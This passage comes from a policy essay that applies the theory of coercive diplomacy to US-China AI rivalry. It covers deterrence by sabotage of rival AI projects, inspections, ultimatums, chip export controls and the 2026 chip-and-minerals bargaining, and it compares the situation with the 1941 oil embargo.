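| The threatener can monitor the line | No, and events may move too fast | Most projections leave months or years to react |
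| The threatener can communicate it clearly | Not yet | Deterrence can work with some ambiguity |
| It has the means to carry out the threat | It can delay a project but probably not stop it | Security is lax, data centres are hard to hide, and chip supply is fragile |
| It has the will | Uncertain, though small early steps could demonstrate it | Security officials understand the stakes, and norms will change |
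| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Probably not, if the prize is world dominance | Sabotage need not stop a project to be useful |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain: fear could make it cautious or reckless | No state would race at any cost against a robust response |

Events in 2026 support MIRI on the first condition. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably by November, while human researchers remained in charge. No single day's progress would have justified an attack, and the same may be true of the last steps to full automation.

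The demand for inspections also has a flaw. MIRI points out that a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to punish the crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying they already do and move to verification because the alternative is worse. A state could instead punish a rival for refusing inspectors, since anyone can see a refusal. But the coercing state might then have to attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot. MIRI considers a similar option, threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and warns that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

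*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, raises a central problem for George's theory. A threat persuades only if the punishment is worse than compliance. A state that halts its AI programme loses the programme, which is also what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and could be steered away from the riskiest methods. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it does little to show that the rival would choose to stop, unless the coercer offered to stop as well. According to the MIRI post, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly in the war games its author had seen, and both kept going at a slower pace.

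Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, because the target can make threats of its own. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals as proof that a vague red line can deter, since no rival has brought down the American power grid. But if those warnings deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter the cyberattacks on American data centres that MAIM depends on.

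Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks a clear trigger, a visible attack and a reliable way to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, with some justification, that this is the wrong test. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it is finished, so a state could fear sabotage without knowing who would do it. Anonymity works less well for the coercive part of MAIM, because a government can hardly demand inspections anonymously, and unclaimed sabotage leaves the victim unsure what it must do to make it stop.

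The RAND critics worry most about stability. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, which they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it more embarrassing to wait for better evidence.

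### Doing without the threat

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies much less on threats. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary develops. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

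Mazarr suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and strengthen its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He would also disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. In his view, peace held in the Cold War because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, and a doctrine of striking first reverses that logic. However, hidden data centres would defeat any agreement that relied on inspectors counting chips.

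Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge slowly and unevenly, so that no single advance leaves a country helpless. METR's estimate is evidence against slow emergence, though progress could still be uneven.

George listed four alternatives to coercive diplomacy short of war. One is to draw a line and warn that crossing it will bring a strong response, as Hendrycks and Khoja do with fully automated AI research. Another is to delay while exploring a settlement, which George thought sensible when the defender was at a disadvantage or the opponent had a legitimate grievance. Mazarr's promises of restraint could serve this purpose, but the leading side gains most from the delay unless both sides slow down.

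The third alternative is a measured reprisal, which matches the opponent's action in scale. It suits a distinct act such as the theft of a model, if the victim can tell who did it, but there is no obvious reprisal for a rival's research going well.

George's last alternative is a test of capabilities, in which the defender accepts the opponent's ground rules and tries to beat the challenge within them. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Western governments supplied the city by air, which left Moscow to choose between escalating and accepting failure. The closest equivalent is the rideout strategy, which would let China continue while the United States made sure that Chinese progress did not leave the United States defenceless. According to a July 2026 RAND paper, a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were more resilient. But resilience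 would not protect a country from an AI that nobody could control, or from a rival with the dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Anyone who thinks those outcomes are likely will still want a way to make the other side stop.

### Ultimatum or milder pressure

Suppose Washington threatened to sabotage a particular Chinese training run unless Beijing halted it within two weeks. George and Simons list four ways an ultimatum can go wrong, and each applies here.

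Beijing might take a US threat to attack its data centres for a bluff. Governments still regard training AI as normal business and attacks on data centres as outrageous, so the threat would have no precedent to make it believable. Washington would then have to strike or back down, and if it backed down, its next warning would carry less weight.

Beijing might also believe the threat and refuse anyway, because yielding would be humiliating. George and Simons suspect this was part of Saddam Hussein's reasoning. Secrecy would help, as it did when Robert Kennedy delivered his brother's terms in private. A company can pause a training run without the public noticing, so a leader could comply with less embarrassment than Khrushchev suffered.

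The third danger is that the opponent strikes first, as Japan did in 1941. An AI power could also speed up its training run, move the work elsewhere or start sabotaging American projects, and it would know from the deadline how long it had.

Partial compliance is probably the most likely problem. Before the Gulf War, American officials feared that Iraq would announce a partial withdrawal from Kuwait, which might have split the coalition. They prepared detailed plans for this possibility, which journalists called the "nightmare scenario". China could do something similar far more easily. It could stop the training run Washington had named and use the same chips to improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, or start a smaller run under another name. Washington would then have to decide whether that counted as defiance.

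The milder variants, try-and-see and the gradual turning of the screw, avoid much of this problem. They need no deadline, so a government can change course when the forecasts change. It can also learn from the opponent's reaction to each step, and it leaves the opponent less cornered. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend something close to the gradual turning of the screw when they call for escalating interventions against a state that keeps racing regardless.

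Yet George and Simons conclude that the milder variants are unlikely to work when the demand matters greatly to the opponent. Pressure without a deadline gives the opponent little reason to give way now, and each limited step suggests that the coercer is reluctant to go further, as North Vietnam concluded in 1965. Delay would be especially useful to a government with an AI project under way, because it could continue training while improving the project's protection after each step.

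A government that cannot set a believable deadline should ask for less. Mild pressure is more likely to get a rival to declare its large data centres or admit inspectors than to abandon superintelligence. The government should also start early, since George and Simons found that opponents more readily stop something they have just begun than undo something they have finished. If a time limit is necessary, an event would be a better trigger than a forecast, because nobody would need to know when superintelligence will arrive. For instance, two governments could agree in advance that work at a site must pause within three days if inspectors find undeclared chips there.

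## Reaching the companies and choosing what to offer

A leader can comply with a demand only if the people doing the work obey. George and Simons therefore looked for strong leadership in the opponent's government as well as the coercer's. Khrushchev controlled his diplomats and the captains of the ships bringing missiles to Cuba, so the ships turned back when he decided they should. In AI, companies do most of the work, and they have shareholders, foreign customers and lobbyists.

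### How far the governments control the companies

The US and Chinese governments can both stop a company when they are determined to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. Beijing can also block Chinese companies' imports. Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips each. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that very few had arrived by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

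In both cases, outsiders could easily see whether the company had obeyed. But a government that ordered a laboratory to stop a line of research would depend largely on the laboratory's staff to find out whether the work had stopped.

Washington has found the chip trade harder to control, partly because its officials disagree. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, and American officials suspect it of passing chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*). Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report from unnamed sources that President Donald Trump approved curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled.

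Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is close to Trump and favours selling chips to China. He resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing denies. Nvidia's board ruled out his return but reinstated him eleven days after he left. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government", and that Trump said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. Washington evidently has influence over Nvidia, but its officials disagree on what to use it for.

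Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of a Chinese server maker. Washington blacklisted the parent company in 2023 but not Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the machines ended up serving customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7% through smuggling.

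Charlie Andrade's *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest at the University of California San Diego, is more hopeful. Andrade counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI in the two countries, most of them closely tied to a state. With so few organisations to reach, a government can summon their chief executives individually, whereas American trade policy had to reach some 50,000 exporters, and many firms rerouted their business through other countries.

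Andrade is right about demands on the laboratories themselves, such as a demand to declare large training runs or admit inspectors. But the laboratories get their compute from a much larger group of server makers, resellers and data centre owners, many of them in third countries, and the Aivres case looks much like the rerouting that defeated the tariffs. Andrade also concedes that control is already weakening. Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models across Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and a model cannot be recalled once outsiders have downloaded its weights. In the United States, the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use, so even a laboratory that works with the government may refuse its terms.

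During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy carefully chose the first ship for the navy to board, but companies can send signals that no government chose. In 2016 Google DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in publications about military AI. The Chinese military had treated a company's game-playing program as a measure of American power. An ill-timed product launch could similarly disturb a negotiation, especially if the other side assumed the government had planned it.

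### The trouble with offering chips

AI chips, the obvious thing for Washington to offer Beijing, would add to the capability in dispute, whereas Kennedy's concessions did not make the missiles in Cuba more dangerous. One company's full allotment of 75,000 H200s is more than twice what a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need, and the chips would still be in China if the bargain later collapsed.

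Beijing may not want American chips. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese officials see them as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time. On this account, they would rather accept weaker chips while Huawei and other domestic suppliers improve than depend on the United States permanently.

Washington has misjudged an inducement before. In April 1965 Lyndon Johnson publicly offered economic aid and said privately that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, could not resist it. George and Simons think Hanoi would have seen the offer as a bribe to abandon its allies in the South.

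But MacCarthy's account is too simple. Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad on a large scale, and Beijing protested when Washington moved to restrict this. One possible explanation is that renting gives the companies computing power without taking domestic customers from Huawei. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports analysts' view that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing power, while demand for cheap AI services speeds up the move to domestic chips. China apparently still wants foreign computing power, on terms that protect its own industry.

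The offer to lift American chip controls will also lose value as China's chip industry improves. Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode, and explains the controls this way. The same reasoning applies to lifting them, since China will give up less for Nvidia's chips once Huawei's are nearly as good.

### Bargaining with chips and minerals, 2022–2026

| Date | What happened |
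|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| December 2024 | After Washington widens its chip controls, Beijing bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| November 2025 | In a trade truce, Beijing suspends the ban until 27 November 2026, and Washington suspends a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries |
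| May 2026 | Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing; the two sides discuss AI safety but sign nothing |
| September 2026 | The two governments agree to set up an AI safety dialogue and a line for reporting incidents |
| 16 November 2026 | Washington announces limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres |
| 19 November 2026 | The limits take effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
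| 24 November 2026 | Beijing extends its suspension of the minerals ban to 10 January 2027 |

Beijing's conduct fits George's theory better than Washington's. Washington attached no demand to its 2022 controls, whereas Beijing used minerals to try to stop Washington from tightening them. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology curbs and China would keep critical minerals flowing. Beijing therefore had a demand, an inducement and a date. It could also carry out its threat simply by letting the suspension of its ban lapse.

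The threat was serious because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and American manufacturers need such minerals for chips and military equipment. According to The Straits Times, Chinese export controls had already helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The threat was coercive diplomacy in George's sense, though American officials might call it blackmail, because Washington had already begun to tighten its own controls.

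Washington imposed new curbs in November anyway. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of a standard measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports.

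The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Within hours, Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and would make a decision. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) quotes his worry that acting could cause "a blow-up with China". Beijing's threat had not stopped the rule, but it clearly worried him.

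A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule ran counter to the consensus between the two sides. BIS presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Because the consensus was not in writing, Beijing could call the rule a new restriction while Washington could call it enforcement of existing ones.

Beijing then held off retaliating, at least for the moment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told reporters that different American agencies had "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington made up its mind. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Huang had reassured the Chinese. The confusion in Washington may therefore have helped prevent retaliation. But it would weaken an American threat, because Beijing would have good reason to wait for Trump to overrule it.

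Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Beijing's suspension of the minerals ban and Washington's suspension of its subsidiaries rule both expire before then, on 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Both governments will therefore have to decide on renewal before Beijing knows how strictly Washington will enforce the new limits.

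The Shenzhen summit settled very little on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

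Since then Washington has sounded tougher. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. In early December Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida this month.

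### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo against Japan is a closer comparison for the chip controls than Cuba, because it cut off a supply the target badly needed. Franklin Roosevelt's administration wanted Japan to leave China and knew how much Japan depended on American oil. It delayed an embargo because Roosevelt and some of his advisers feared that Japan would respond by seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

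In July 1941 Roosevelt chose a less severe policy than the one that followed, but he communicated it loosely. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused to grant Japan licences to buy petroleum, which in effect imposed a full embargo. Acheson and at least three members of the cabinet did not expect Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt let the policy stand after he learned of it. Japan's leaders decided to go to war by early December unless Washington softened its demands, and they attacked American bases at Pearl Harbor and in the Philippines as well as the Indies.

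George and Simons put most of the blame on the size of the American demand. But they also think that Acheson turned Roosevelt's best inducement, access to oil, into a punishment. They suggest that closer supervision might have led to a settlement, though they grant that some historians think war was coming anyway. Japan's government also had little control over its army commanders in China, so it might not have been able to carry out the American demand even if it had accepted it.

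If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, Lutnick held back curbs that the president had approved, the reverse of what Acheson had done. In either case, the target cannot tell how much of the pressure reflects the president's own policy, so it may concede too little or prepare for the worst.

The comparison fails in mostly reassuring ways. Japan's oil reserves shrank as it used them, so its leaders felt they had to fight soon or not at all, whereas a chip keeps working for years. China also makes some AI chips of its own, and it can retaliate by restricting mineral exports rather than by using force. Japan could hope to capture oil wells. The nearest equivalent for China would be Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the factories there rely on foreign machines and supplies that would probably stop arriving after an invasion. The United States and China also now both have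 nuclear weapons. The resemblance would grow, however, if Chinese leaders came to expect superintelligence within a year or two, because losing chips might then feel as urgent to them as losing oil did to Japan's leaders.

### Making an offer that Beijing could accept

Under George's framework, Washington should settle who is in charge before it threatens or offers anything. One office, answering directly to the president, should control the demand, the export rules and the concessions. It should also know which American companies it can give orders to and exactly what it can order them to stop doing. Beijing needs to know the same about its laboratories, including their work on rented chips abroad.

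A president may not be able to deliver what he offers. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes a measure that would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. If the measure passes, Trump could offer to relax the controls and Congress could stop him. Beijing seems to be relying on Xi's rapport with Trump and may be underestimating this risk.

George and Simons warn that leaders who lack good information tend to assume an opponent thinks as they do. Washington should therefore pay attention to what China has accepted and refused. The blocked H200s are better evidence of what Beijing wants than Nvidia's view that China is a natural customer. Washington would learn more about Beijing's priorities, at little risk, by making a small offer early, such as relief from one tariff.

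Another advantage of tariff relief is that it does not directly add to China's AI capability. Rented compute is a harder case because a company could keep any model it had already trained. The November rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips in American data centres, where Washington could monitor their use and cut off access, but Beijing fears such a cutoff. China's own inducement, the sale of minerals, has a similar flaw for Beijing because the minerals help American companies make chips and weapons.

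The best inducement may be for the United States to pause its own comparable work. This would reduce the danger instead of adding to it, and it would answer the suspicion that Washington only wants to stay ahead. But it would require real control over American companies, and Beijing might refuse, since it has dismissed the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

The two sides should put the terms of any exchange in writing. George and Simons note that an opponent considering giving way may want assurance that the coercer will not make further demands. Washington might promise, for example, to suspend a particular tariff once inspectors had counted the chips at named sites, and to restore it only if Beijing turned the inspectors away. The two governments should also specify in the text whether closing a loophole in the chip controls counts as a new restriction, since they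 have already quarrelled over that.
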